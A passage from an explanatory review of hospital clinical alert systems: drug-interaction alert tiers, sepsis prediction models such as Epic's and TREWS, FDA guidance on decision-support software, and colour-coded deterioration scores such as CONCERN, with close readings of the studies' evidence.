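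The typed reasons at Leuven were more useful, mainly because a pharmacist read them and could check them against the prescriptions. Without that check, the 88 false answers would have looked the same as thousands of true ones.

### Colours that do not interrupt

In 2016, Samsung Medical Center in Seoul introduced software that shows drug alerts under the order while the doctor is still typing it, rather than in pop-ups. The alerts are red, orange or blue for high, medium or low severity. An alert disappears if the doctor changes the order as advised, but the doctor can also ignore it and carry on.

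Cha, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate*, followed 993 doctors and 2.7 million alerts over the first 18 months. Doctors overrode 61.9% of the alerts, a far lower share than in Leuven. The two rates aren't really comparable, though, because the researchers in Seoul had to infer each response from the finished order. Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System*, tested this method on a sample of charts from the hospital's emergency department and found it 95% accurate. The method can show that a doctor changed an order after an alert, but not that the alert was the reason. The software checks an order as the doctor types, so some alerts may concern a dose the doctor was about to correct anyway.

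The override rate began to rise around the twelfth month. On average, doctors overrode 4.9 percentage points more of their alerts in the last six months than in the first twelve. The rise occurred across the hospital, and new staff can't explain it, because the study included only doctors who had prescribed in every month. It was larger among doctors who received more alerts, which would fit with doctors growing tired of them. The New York study looked for this kind of gradual decline in response to six new reminders and did not find it.

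Fatigue is only one possible cause. The number of alerts also rose after the first year, and the supplier updated the drug database every month, so the later alerts may have been less useful. Cha and colleagues did not judge whether the overrides were appropriate. They also didn't separate the alerts by colour, so their results can't show whether doctors took red more seriously than blue.

### Repairing a tier

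Leuven's figures suggest how a hospital can fix its alerts. The hospital can count them by rule, start with the few rules that produce most of them, and find out why those alerts are so often wrong. It can then correct each rule, move it to a lower tier, or delete it.

The Leuven hospital corrected its rules for 27 common interactions by replacing the 14-day window with one based on how the drugs interact and how long they stay active. The software now warns about a newer anticoagulant after heparin only if the two prescriptions are within 12 hours of each other. After warfarin, which wears off slowly, the limit is four days. In *Impact of Tailored Screening Intervals on the Burden of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts*, Van De Sijpe, Walgraeve and colleagues (2024) compared 50 random days before the change with 50 after it. Very severe alerts fell 64%, from 3,181 to 1,140, and severe alerts fell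 by about a fifth. The study measured the number of alerts, so it can't show whether prescribers took the remaining ones more seriously.

Other false alarms can be avoided only with data about the patient. Erlangen University Hospital in Germany had carefully tailored its alert software before introducing it. Even so, Bauer, Busse and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts*, found that a third of the alerts for 160 patients were in the top tier. Pharmacists checked all of these and a few dozen duplicate alerts, 647 in total. They judged 535 correct about the drugs, but only 105 of those relevant to the patient. For example, candesartan and spironolactone can together raise potassium dangerously, but the pharmacists judged the alert irrelevant if the patient's potassium was normal.

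*Evaluation of Context-Specific Alerts for Potassium-Increasing Drug-Drug Interactions* describes software that had put every drug combination that can raise potassium in the top tier and told doctors never to prescribe it. Researchers in Belgium changed the software to use the patient's latest potassium result to choose between that warning, a request to monitor potassium and no alert. The number of alerts fell by 92.8%, and acceptance rose from 5.7% to 86.5%.

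Much of that rise came from a change in what counted as acceptance. Before, doctors had to avoid the combination for an alert to count as accepted. Afterwards, measuring potassium was enough for alerts in the middle tier, and some doctors had probably been doing that all along. Still, it is better to request a blood test the patient needs than something most doctors will refuse.

Muylle, Gentens and colleagues (2021) evaluated a broader fix, in which a hospital made six changes at once, including new severity grades, shorter time windows, the use of patient data and phone calls from pharmacists. The share of alerts in the top tier fell from 92.0% to 38.4%, and acceptance rose from 6.3% to 25.5%. The share of alerts after which patients avoided the dangerous combination rose less, from 46.7% to 54.4%. So even before the changes, when prescribers seemed to be ignoring nearly every alert, almost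 half of the combinations never reached the patient.

Sometimes the software has the right data but uses it badly. In Geneva, the QT score included drugs prescribed only as needed. Simona and colleagues calculated that regular drugs alone would have triggered 82 of the 154 alerts. The Jeddah researchers proposed 14 corrections and four deletions that they expected to remove about 32% of red alerts, but this figure is a projection, not a trial result.

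### What a deleted alert might have caught

Correcting a rule is usually safer than deleting it. Deleting the anticoagulant rule would have halved Leuven's top tier but removed the warning in the 88 cases where a patient had prescriptions for both drugs. The pharmacists would probably have missed those cases too, because they found them by reviewing overrides. With the shorter windows, the software can still warn about a real overlap, and *The Impact of Customized Screening Intervals* (2024) reports that the change did not reduce sensitivity.

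Bayview took a bigger risk by deleting a whole tier of alerts based on a commercial severity grade. Among orders with a single alert, clinicians accepted 223 fewer interaction alerts in the five months after the change than in the five months before. The study did not measure harm to patients, so nobody knows how many of those 223 would have prevented an injury. The researchers acknowledge that the hospital may have removed some important warnings and kept some trivial ones.

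Even studies that measure harm can miss it when it is rare. In the potassium study, the odds of a patient's potassium rising too high were about the same before and after the change (odds ratio 1.09), but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.17 to 6.92. The new tiers could therefore have cut the odds by more than 80% or increased them nearly sevenfold. Before deleting a rule, a hospital can learn more by running it in shadow mode, where the software records its alerts without showing them to clinicians. Pharmacists can then check the records for true warnings.

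The best evidence that removing alerts can help patients comes from a randomized trial in nine Dutch intensive care units. According to NEJM Journal Watch, a panel of intensive care doctors and pharmacists judged only 62% of potential interaction alerts clinically relevant. The units then showed only alerts about high-risk drug combinations. *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients* reports that patients received 12–14% fewer high-risk combinations and spent less time in intensive care. Four of the nine units had not used interaction alerts before, so some of the benefit may have come from adding alerts rather than removing them. The trial's main outcome counted only combinations the panel considered high-risk, so it could not detect harm from the others.

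## Sepsis alerts: one threshold, many false alarms

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection that damages the organs, and patients do better when treatment starts early. Unlike a drug interaction alert, a sepsis alert is based on an estimate of what is happening, or about to happen, in the patient's body. The best-known software for detecting sepsis gives each patient a risk score and issues an alert only when the score passes a single threshold.

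### Why sepsis is hard to flag

Sepsis is uncommon even in hospitals. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) found it in 3.3% of 227,091 visits to four US hospital systems. When so few patients have a condition, even a fairly accurate model produces mostly false alarms.

It is also hard to say who has sepsis and when it began. Its symptoms overlap with those of other illnesses, so researchers identify cases afterwards by applying rules to the records, and the rules differ. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) applied three common definitions to the same 198,494 visits at Mass General Brigham, a hospital system in Massachusetts. Depending on the definition, sepsis occurred in 2.9%, 2.0% or 1.2% of visits, and the median time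 from arrival to onset ranged from 1.7 to 5.8 hours. The same alert could therefore be early under one definition, late under another and a false alarm under the third.

Clinicians often suspect sepsis before the software flags it. They may then order a blood culture, antibiotics and a test for lactate, which rises when organs are short of oxygen. These orders go into the electronic health record, where a model can use them as inputs. An alert that follows the orders may be correct but gives the clinicians no new information.

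Research definitions of sepsis also depend on what clinicians suspected. Under Sepsis-3, the definition researchers use most, an infection counts as suspected only if clinicians took a culture and gave antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody noticed or treated does not count as a missed case.

### Epic's first model

Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model gave each patient a score from 0 to 100 and updated it every 15 minutes. Each hospital chose the score that would trigger an alert. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled external studies that used thresholds of 5, 6 and 8.

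Researchers usually summarize the accuracy of such a model with the AUROC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUROC of 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the pooled result from outside studies was 0.65.

A 2021 test at the University of Michigan did the most damage to the model's reputation. Andrew Wong and colleagues found that the model missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis and produced more than 40 alerts for each case that began within the next 24 hours.

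Later work suggested that much of the model's apparent accuracy reflected what clinicians already suspected. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 commentary, one measure of its accuracy fell from 87% to 63% when researchers used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% when they used only data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. The first model used antibiotic orders as an input, which probably explains part of the drop. Staff at one hospital system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023, according to the same commentary.

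### The revised model

In 2022, Epic released a second version that each hospital system can train on its own patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, but more than 100 healthcare organizations still had the first version.

Wong and colleagues tested the second version in 2023–25 at four health systems, including Michigan. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients. To compare the hospitals fairly, they set each one's threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. The table shows what these thresholds would have meant for staff. The share of visits flagged is calculated from the study's other figures.

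| Hospital system | Threshold score | Visits flagged | Flagged visits with sepsis | Alerts per case in the next 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | about 19% | 13% | 35 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | about 15% | 26% | 26 |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | about 8% | 25% | 22 |
| MetroHealth | 35 | about 5% | 20% | 21 |

The positive predictive value was 13% to 26%, nearly double the first version's 7% to 14% at the same sensitivity. Even so, at least 74% of flagged patients did not have sepsis.

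The last column looks much worse than the one before it because it counts alerts rather than patients. A stable patient with a high score can pass the threshold again every 15 minutes. An alert three days before a patient develops sepsis counts as correct over the whole visit, but as a false alarm over the next 12 hours. Hospitals can silence repeat alerts for a few hours, and Wong and colleagues found that this would greatly reduce the number of alerts. But it would not make the remaining alerts much more accurate.

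The threshold scores also matter when designing coloured tiers for such a model. A score of 30 is more than twice Michigan's threshold but below Emory's. If Epic had sold the model with a red tier starting at 30, red would have meant something different at each hospital.

The 60% is also a little high. The model can't score patients reliably in their first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis before then. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. If they count as missed, the threshold there caught only about 42% of cases.

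The second version depends less on clinicians' suspicion than the first. When the researchers required correct predictions to come before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03. At Mass General Brigham, Dutta and colleagues found no drop when they used only scores from before the first culture or antibiotic order. But the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they used only scores from before the first lactate order, so the second version still depends partly on clinicians' suspicion.

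Mass General Brigham ran the model in shadow mode, with alerts hidden from clinicians, which avoids a problem with the four-system study. When clinicians can see an alert, it may prompt them to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders can make the patient count as a sepsis case, so a false alarm is recorded as correct. This effect was probably small, because the rate of sepsis at the four systems did not change after the new model arrived. The silent test also gave similar results. At a threshold of 9, the model caught 82% of cases, and staff would have had to assess 8.7 patients to find one with sepsis.

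### Asking clinicians to confirm or dismiss

Johns Hopkins developed a different system, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), and introduced it at five hospitals in and around Maryland. According to Scientific American, TREWS notes in the patient's record that the patient is at risk and lists the reasons. The clinician can open the alert and enter whether the patient has sepsis.

*Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports on 469,419 visits over two years. TREWS gave 31,591 alerts, flagging about 7% of visits, and caught 82% of sepsis cases. Clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts, 73% of them within three hours. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated.

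In the reported results, TREWS was much more precise than Epic's second version. Both caught about 82% of cases, but Epic's model flagged about 21% of visits at Mass General Brigham to do so. The comparison is rough because the two studies had different patients and definitions of sepsis. TREWS also gave an alert only after a sign of organ damage appeared, a change its developers made at clinicians' request. Waiting for this sign reduces false alarms but may leave clinicians less time to act.

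The clinicians' answers partly separated the true alerts from the false ones. About half of the patients whose alerts they confirmed met the researchers' criteria for sepsis, compared with about one in eight of those whose alerts they dismissed. In effect, the clinicians sorted a single tier into two. But the dismissed group included about 2,200 patients with sepsis, or 29% of the sepsis patients whose alerts clinicians evaluated. Some of these dismissals may have been correct at the time, because clinicians were judging whether the patient had sepsis then, not whether it would develop later. Clinicians more often dismissed alerts about patients without the typical symptoms, the same patients for whom an alert could add most.

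Clinicians evaluated 89% of TREWS alerts, compared with the 13% acknowledged at the hospital system that used Epic's model, although evaluating an alert is not the same as acknowledging one. The 2026 commentary gives much of the credit to the nurses and intensive care doctors who helped design TREWS. The smaller number of alerts probably helped too. Even with TREWS, clinicians were less likely to evaluate an alert promptly if there had been many in the previous 24 hours, which fits the overload explanation of alert fatigue.

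### What fast confirmation shows about deaths

When a clinician confirmed a TREWS alert within three hours, patients with sepsis got their first antibiotic order about 1.85 hours sooner than when clinicians dismissed the alert or left it unanswered. They were also less likely to die. This comparison does not establish that the alert saved lives, although the commentary describes the study as a trial that showed reduced mortality.

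But the study did not randomly assign patients to have an alert or not. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a review of 11 studies in emergency care, classifies it as a cohort study. Every patient in the mortality comparison had an alert, so the comparison is between fast responses and slow or absent ones, not between having an alert and having none.

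Patients whose alerts got a fast response may have differed in ways that also affect survival. A patient with a fever and an obvious infection is easier to recognize, and may be easier to treat, than one with several failing organs and an unclear diagnosis. Clinicians were more likely to dismiss alerts about patients who were very ill in other ways. They were also more likely to dismiss alerts in the evening and at night, perhaps because staff were busier, which may have slowed the rest of the patient's care too. A doctor who was already about to order antibiotics would also have found the alert easy to confirm. The researchers adjusted for the differences they could measure, but the record doesn't contain everything a clinician sees at the bedside.

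The comparison would instead understate the benefit of a fast response if clinicians responded fastest to the patients who looked closest to death.

A randomized trial avoids most of these problems. The review describes one in Thailand in which about 68% of sepsis patients in the machine-learning alert group got antibiotics within an hour of arriving, compared with about 60% under usual care. This is better evidence that an alert can speed up treatment, but the trial tested a different system, and earlier antibiotics do not necessarily mean fewer deaths.

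### A graded test for suspected sepsis

The Sepsis ImmunoScore, from the company Prenosis, has four risk categories instead of one threshold. In 2024 it became the first AI diagnostic for sepsis authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), according to *The Sepsis ImmunoScore Predicts Sepsis, Mortality, and Deterioration Better than Clinical Scores*.

The ImmunoScore works more like a laboratory test than an alarm. Epic's model scores every adult in the hospital, but the ImmunoScore is for adults whom clinicians are already evaluating for suspected sepsis. According to *From sepsis biomarker discovery to regulated in vitro diagnostics*, the ImmunoScore combines up to 22 items from the patient's record, including lactate and two blood markers of inflammation and infection, to estimate the risk of sepsis within 24 hours.

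Restricting the test to suspected cases makes a positive result more likely to be correct, because sepsis is more common among those patients. But the test can't help a patient whom nobody suspects of having sepsis.

The ImmunoScore's accuracy is good but not exceptional. *Recent advances in early screening and diagnosis of sepsis* gives an AUROC of 0.85 in the patients used to develop the score and 0.81 in a separate group. These figures look no better than those for Epic's second version, but the ImmunoScore's task is harder because it has to distinguish sepsis from other illnesses in patients who all look as if they might have it. Epic's model is also tested on patients who are plainly well, and giving them low scores raises its AUROC.

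The risk categories are meant to predict more than a diagnosis, and researchers have also tested the score against deaths in hospital, admission to intensive care, and the need for a ventilator or for drugs that raise blood pressure. *Evaluation of an FDA-Authorized AI Biomarker of Sepsis to Predict Mortality* (Updike, Lopez-Espina and colleagues, 2026) tracked the score over time in patients at six US hospitals. Eight of its ten authors work for Prenosis.

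A category can predict death well without changing what clinicians do. If doctors would already treat the sickest-looking patients as emergencies, a "very high" result may only confirm their judgement. The middle categories could be more useful, but only if each leads to a different decision, such as starting antibiotics now or waiting two hours for another test. Researchers have so far tested how well the score predicts, but have not yet shown that patients do better when clinicians act on the categories.

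Duke University's Sepsis Watch classifies patients as at moderate risk, at high risk or already septic. As in Brigham's old drug alerts, the tier determined what the nurse had to do. According to *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*, nurses watched the alerts on iPads and were supposed to phone an emergency doctor immediately about any high-risk patient. A researcher who shadowed the staff found that nurses who followed this rule ran into problems, partly because it disrupted the usual way of working.

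### When a nurse thinks the alert is wrong

Some hospitals have required nurses to start tests or treatment after an alert. Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California, was sure that a sepsis alert was wrong because the software had not accounted for her patient's leukaemia. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report, she said hospital rules required nurses to follow the sepsis protocol for any flagged patient. She could override the alert only with a doctor's approval, and she said she could face discipline if she was wrong. She drew the patient's blood, although this could expose him to infection and add to his bill.

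Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes a case in which Adam Hart, an emergency nurse in Nevada, refused to follow a sepsis alert. The alert appeared for an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure, and the charge nurse told Hart to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart had noticed a dialysis catheter below the patient's collarbone. Her kidneys were failing, so a large volume of fluid could have ended up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead anyway because of the alert. A doctor overheard the argument and ordered dopamine, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid. Manila Bulletin's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back* reports instead that the patient got a slow infusion of fluids. In both versions, the doctor changed the treatment after Hart objected. The hospital declined to comment on the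 case but said it uses AI to support its staff's judgement, not to replace it.

The hospitals' protocols, not the software, turned an uncertain estimate into something close to a hard stop that kept both nurses from withholding care. This is risky when the alert is usually wrong. With Epic's second version at Michigan's 60% threshold, giving fluids to every flagged patient would mean treating nearly seven patients without sepsis for each one who had it.

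Requiring a nurse to assess every flagged patient is much easier to defend, because the assessment seldom harms the patient, but it still takes time. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at Kaiser Permanente in California, told Scientific American that about half of the alerts from a central monitoring team were false, yet hospital policy required bedside staff to evaluate every one. He said this took nurses away from patients they already knew to be at high risk. Kaiser replied that its care teams make the decisions and that it tests and monitors its tools rigorously.

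These cases come from nurses who objected, and in Hart's case a doctor agreed, so they can't show how often a nurse's objection is mistaken. The TREWS figures suggest that mistakes are common enough to matter, since clinicians dismissed more than a quarter of the alerts they evaluated for patients who had sepsis. A reasonable protocol might require a prompt assessment but let the nurse delay treatment while a doctor reviews the objection. That would have suited Hart's patient, who needed a different treatment from the one in the sepsis protocol and needed it quickly.

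### How the FDA treats sepsis alarms and risk scores

US law exempts decision support software from regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions, which FDA (2026) sets out in its guidance. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as a heart tracing. It must work from medical information, such as test results, and it must support a health professional's decision without directing it. The professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so as not to rely mainly on the software.

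Software that analyses a patient's record to detect sepsis and alert a clinician does not qualify for the exemption, although drug interaction alerts can. The FDA gives such software as an example of a device because it produces a specific diagnostic output or directive and supports a time-critical decision.

The reasoning is based partly on automation bias, which the FDA considers stronger in an emergency, when clinicians have little time to weigh other information. Showing the reasons for an alert, as TREWS does, therefore isn't enough for an exemption if the clinician has no time to examine them.

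The FDA's treatment of risk scores depends heavily on the time frame. The agency does not intend to enforce device rules for software that predicts a patient's future risk of a heart attack or similar event from facts such as blood pressure and smoking, provided it meets the other conditions in the FDA's guidance. If the same software predicts an event within the next 24 hours, it remains a regulated device. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the guidance gives several examples of acceptable risk scores but doesn't exempt all of them.

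The FDA's 2022 guidance listed time-critical decisions as a separate ground for failing the third condition, which concerns support for a professional's judgement. The FDA dropped that ground in January 2026, and some readers concluded that time-critical software could now be exempt. *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, from the consultancy Hardian Health, explains that they were wrong because several examples in the guidance still classify such software as a device. The FDA also states under the fourth condition that a clinician facing a critical, urgent decision is unlikely to have time for an independent review. National Law Review noticed some of the old wording in the revised text and suggested that it might be an oversight. On 29 January, the FDA corrected and reissued the guidance, removing references to time-critical decisions from two pages but keeping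 the sepsis example.

The FDA's guidance is not legally binding, and it concerns software. The FDA can treat a sepsis alarm as a device because a clinician may have too little time to question it, but the guidance does not address hospital protocols, such as a rule that a nurse must get a doctor's approval before overriding an alarm.

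## Colour-coded risk scores for deteriorating hospital patients

Because hospital patients can deteriorate for reasons other than sepsis, many hospitals also use an early warning score, which uses vital signs and other data to estimate the risk of any serious deterioration. They often divide the score into coloured tiers.

Hospitals differ widely in how they use the Epic Deterioration Index, the score built into Epic's software, and in who acts on it. Houston Methodist, in Texas, shows it as a colour-coded number that nurses and doctors can look up on the patient's chart. A hospital network in New Jersey sends red scores straight to its rapid response teams, the critical care staff who come to an ordinary ward when a patient is deteriorating. In a third, intermediate design, the patient's own nurse and doctor must discuss what to do when they receive an alert.

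### A colour based on nurses' worry

The best evidence for the passive design comes from a system called CONCERN (Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by RNs). Nurses often notice small changes in a patient, such as paler skin or slight confusion, before the vital signs change much. They then tend to check the patient more often, and the electronic health record stores the time of every check. CONCERN uses the timing of these checks to estimate how worried the nurses are.

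Patient Safety Solutions' *New Early Warning System Integrates Nurse Surveillance Patterns* (2025) gives examples of what a nurse on an ordinary ward might do, such as measuring a patient's breathing every two hours, taking vital signs in the middle of the night, or withholding a scheduled drug because the patient is unstable. The wording of the nurses' notes adds a little more information.

*The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, a trial protocol by Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2021), defines green as low risk, yellow as increased risk without active deterioration yet, and red as deterioration that has begun. Patients stay grey until the software has 12 hours of records. The designers consider yellow the most important colour because the team may still be able to prevent deterioration at that stage. They expect red to make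 less difference because clinicians will usually know already that the patient is deteriorating.

This reverses the usual logic of severity tiers, in which the top tier matters most. If CONCERN works as its designers intend, a hospital could learn little about the system's value by counting responses to red scores.

To prevent over-flagging, the software limits the share of patients who can be yellow or red. The protocol gives the limits as 2–3% red and 20–25% yellow in one passage, and as 2% and 10% in another. On a 30-bed ward, these limits would allow an average of fewer than one red patient and between three and eight yellow ones. If the software enforces the limits strictly, a patient's colour depends partly on how ill the other patients are, and someone who would normally be red could stay yellow when many others are very ill.

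Clinicians who helped design CONCERN didn't want alerts that interrupted them, so it appears only as a coloured circle in the patient list, with an asterisk if the colour has changed in the past hour. Clinicians can click on the circle to see the reasons for its colour, but they aren't required to respond to any colour.

### The CONCERN trial

Rossetti's team tested CONCERN for a year in 74 units of two US health systems and published the results in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. They randomized whole units rather than individual patients, because clinicians who saw colours for some patients might have treated the others differently. The trial covered 60,893 hospital stays, 33,024 of them in units with CONCERN.

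According to NEJM Journal Watch, 0.55% of patients in the CONCERN units died in hospital, compared with 0.95% in the other units. That is one fewer death for every 250 patients. Patient Safety Solutions lists the adjusted results.

| Outcome | Change with CONCERN | Adjusted ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 35.6% lower risk | 0.64 |
| Length of stay | 11.2% shorter | 0.91 |
| Sepsis | 7.5% lower risk | 0.93 |
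| Unplanned transfer to intensive care | 24.9% higher risk | 1.25 |

The two figures for length of stay don't quite match, since a ratio of 0.91 would mean a 9% reduction. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* puts the difference at more than half a day. More than 99% of patients in the comparison units survived, so the number leaving the hospital alive could not have risen by more than about 1%. The widely quoted increase of 12%, which Casey (2025) attributes to one of CONCERN's developers in *How AI Uses Nurses’ Expertise to Detect Patient Deterioration Earlier in Hospitals*, therefore can't be right as stated. The developer may have meant that patients went home alive at a faster rate.

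A one-third drop in deaths is a very large effect for a coloured circle, especially as clinicians at Brigham had responded almost identically to the differently coloured tiers of Epic's drug alerts. The circle may have had more effect because it gave doctors new information. Drug alerts often repeat what the prescriber already knows, but doctors seldom have time to read through nurses' records and may not realize that a nurse is worried.

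For the units with CONCERN, the protocol also provided for posters, pocket cards, about 30 minutes of training and local "champions" to promote the system. All of this may have made staff more alert to deterioration in general, and the trial can't separate that effect from the effect of the colours. Randomizing 74 units also gives less protection against chance differences than randomizing 60,000 patients would. The direction of the result is encouraging, but a second trial would be needed to show whether the effect is that large.

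### Why transfers rose while deaths fell

CONCERN's protocol listed unplanned transfers to intensive care among the outcomes the researchers hoped to reduce. These transfers rose by a quarter instead, and Casey presented the increase as a sign of timely care.

That interpretation is reasonable, though it sounds like an excuse after the fact. A transfer to intensive care is a sign that a patient has become worse, but it is also a treatment. If a team transfers a patient who would otherwise have died on the ward, the hospital records one more transfer and one fewer death. A nervous team could also transfer patients who would have recovered on the ward, which would increase transfers without saving anyone.

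The extra transfers probably can't explain the whole drop in deaths. *Influence of the CONCERN Early Warning System on Unanticipated ICU Transfers*, by Lee, Cato and colleagues, analysed 1,013 stays from the trial that included an unplanned transfer. If those were all the unplanned transfers in the trial, the rate was roughly 1.5% in the usual-care units and 1.8% in the CONCERN units. The difference is just under 0.4 percentage points, about the same as the difference in deaths, so nearly every extra transfer would have had to save a life to explain the whole drop. Some of the benefit probably came from earlier transfers of patients who would have needed intensive care anyway, or from treating patients sooner on the ward.

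Lee and colleagues found that transferred patients from CONCERN units were less likely to die than those from other units. Earlier transfers could explain this, but so could teams starting to transfer patients who were less ill. The second explanation can't account for the trial's main result, which includes patients who were never transferred.

An older study, described in the review *Predicting Patient Deterioration*, found a similar pattern on one of two wards where software sent pager alerts based on patients' vital signs. On that ward, where patients were older and had several illnesses, calls to the emergency team and transfers to intensive care rose and stays became longer, but fewer patients died. There was no difference on the other ward.

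### What clinicians made of each colour

The trial's main results compare units, so they can't show whether clinicians responded more to yellow than to red. The protocol also included a plan to analyse usage logs. Such logs can show that a doctor clicked on the circle, but not whether the doctor went to the bedside because of it.

For *Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2022), Schwartz, George and colleagues interviewed 17 nurses, doctors and other prescribers at two hospitals that were using CONCERN. One physician said they would look into any patient who wasn't green, and would visit the bedside if the chart showed, for example, a newly raised heart rate. This physician therefore treated yellow and red alike when deciding whether to look. A nurse described red as a reason to open the chart and as evidence to use when asking for an intervention.

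*Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features* explains that nurses can find it hard to justify a worry based on subtle signs, especially when the vital signs haven't changed or a prediction model hasn't reached its threshold. A red circle can therefore strengthen a nurse's case, but a green one can weaken it.

CONCERN's designers recognize that clinicians might overlook patients marked green, and the training encourages staff not to treat the colours as definitive. Nurses who know a patient best are probably less prone to this automation bias. One nurse told Schwartz and colleagues that seeing green on a patient she was worried about would reduce her trust in the system, not in her own judgement. A physician thought they would rely more on such a tool during night cover, when they knew the patients less well.

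Some nurses had changed how they documented their work, or said they would, to make the colour match their own view of the patient. This might help if only a few nurses did it, since they could deliberately send a warning through the record. But the developers trained the model on records that nurses had kept for other purposes, so it could become less accurate if many nurses did this. Frequent documentation can also change the colour when nurses aren't worried about the patient. One physician remembered a patient who had turned yellow because of frequent documentation unrelated to deterioration, but still appreciated the prompt to find out what was going on.

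The clinicians disagreed about whether the colours should come with instructions. Some wanted a rule for what to do above a certain score, while others were content to treat the score as a reason to look more closely. None of the 17 worked in intensive care, and all knew that the interviewer belonged to the CONCERN team, which may have made them less critical.

### An alert that requires a conversation

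A workflow chart from Stanford gives an example of such instructions. When the software estimates that a patient has more than a 20% chance of deteriorating in the next 6 to 18 hours, it sends an alert to the phones of the patient's nurse and the junior doctors responsible. The nurse assesses the patient with a second nurse to check whether the alert makes sense. The patient's nurse and the doctors then hold a short "huddle", in person or by phone, about the likely cause and what to do.

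Possible responses include new orders, a specialist's opinion, a transfer, or a talk with the patient or family about the goals of care. The nurse records who took part and what they decided, and the doctors record the likely cause. If the patient's score is still high 24 hours later, the software prompts another huddle.

This is a demanding response, but it doesn't commit anyone to a treatment. The message also gives the risk as about 1 in 5. A red circle doesn't show this number, and a clinician who expects most patients marked red to deteriorate will soon stop trusting it.

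As with sepsis alerts, clinicians' response to a false alarm can make it look correct. In the message, deterioration means a transfer to intensive care or a call to the rapid response team, and a huddle can lead to either.

Stanford's workflow has one threshold. A score with two thresholds lets a hospital ask less of staff at the lower one. For example, nurses could check vital signs more often for moderate-risk patients, and a doctor could consider intensive care for high-risk patients. This only works if the score is reasonably accurate at both levels. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six scores across 362,926 hospital stays. The most accurate was eCARTv5, a machine-learning model with an AUROC of 0.895. It also had the highest positive predictive value at both the moderate-risk and high-risk thresholds.

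The National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which doesn't use AI, came second with an AUROC of 0.831, so a hospital that can't install eCART doesn't necessarily need another AI model.

But accurate alerts don't necessarily improve outcomes. *Predicting Patient Deterioration* describes a 2013 randomized trial of alerts from a two-tier score, with 19,116 patients at one US hospital. The alerts were highly specific for death and transfer to intensive care, and the software sent them to the nurse manager in real time. Yet flagged patients died or went to intensive care about as often as those in the comparison group. The trial is a useful contrast to CONCERN because a message sent directly to a person seems more forceful than a circle in a list. The alerts may have failed because the nurse manager could not change the patient's treatment.

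### Sending red alerts to the rapid response team

According to Becker's Hospital Review, a committee at RWJBarnabas Health, a New Jersey network, tested the Epic Deterioration Index and adjusted it because it was too sensitive. The committee set three tiers: green for scores from 0 to 30, yellow for 31 to 59, and red for 60 or more. When a patient turns red, the software texts the rapid response team the main reason for the alert. The committee decided against alerting the bedside nurse or the attending doctor because it wanted to avoid extra work for them and delays for the patient.

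HIT Consultant (2026) argues that most clinical AI stalls because busy nurses and doctors miss passive on-screen notifications. CONCERN is a counterexample, but the worry is plausible, and texting a dedicated team avoids that problem.

Thomas Nahass and colleagues published an evaluation of the programme in *NEJM AI* in July 2026. RWJBarnabas Health (2026) reports that they studied 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals. After the programme began, 37.5% of these patients' stays included a rapid response activation, up from 25.3% before. The death rate fell from 23.1% to 18.6%, and transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly.

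The software automates only the message, although people often call this design automatic activation. Even with the programme, more than 60% of high-risk stays had no recorded activation. The team can apparently look at a red alert and decide not to come, or the patient's own doctors may already be treating the problem. Clinical judgement is still involved, but the programme moves the decision to call from the ward to the team. The team has more experience with critically ill patients but doesn't know the individual patient, while a bedside nurse can see at once that the patient is sitting up and eating lunch.

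The reported reduction in the odds of death was 18% after adjustment for patients' risk. HIT Consultant calls this an 18% reduction in mortality, but odds and risk differ when deaths are this common. From a starting death rate of 23.1%, an 18% reduction in the odds would lower the rate to about 19.8%, a 14% relative reduction in risk. The unadjusted drop was larger, so some of it was probably because the later patients were less ill to begin with.

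Adjustment can't remove every difference between two periods. The network was finishing its move to Epic's record system around this time, and other parts of care may also have improved. Nahass and colleagues credit a combination of staff education, greater awareness, alerts in the record and messages to the team.

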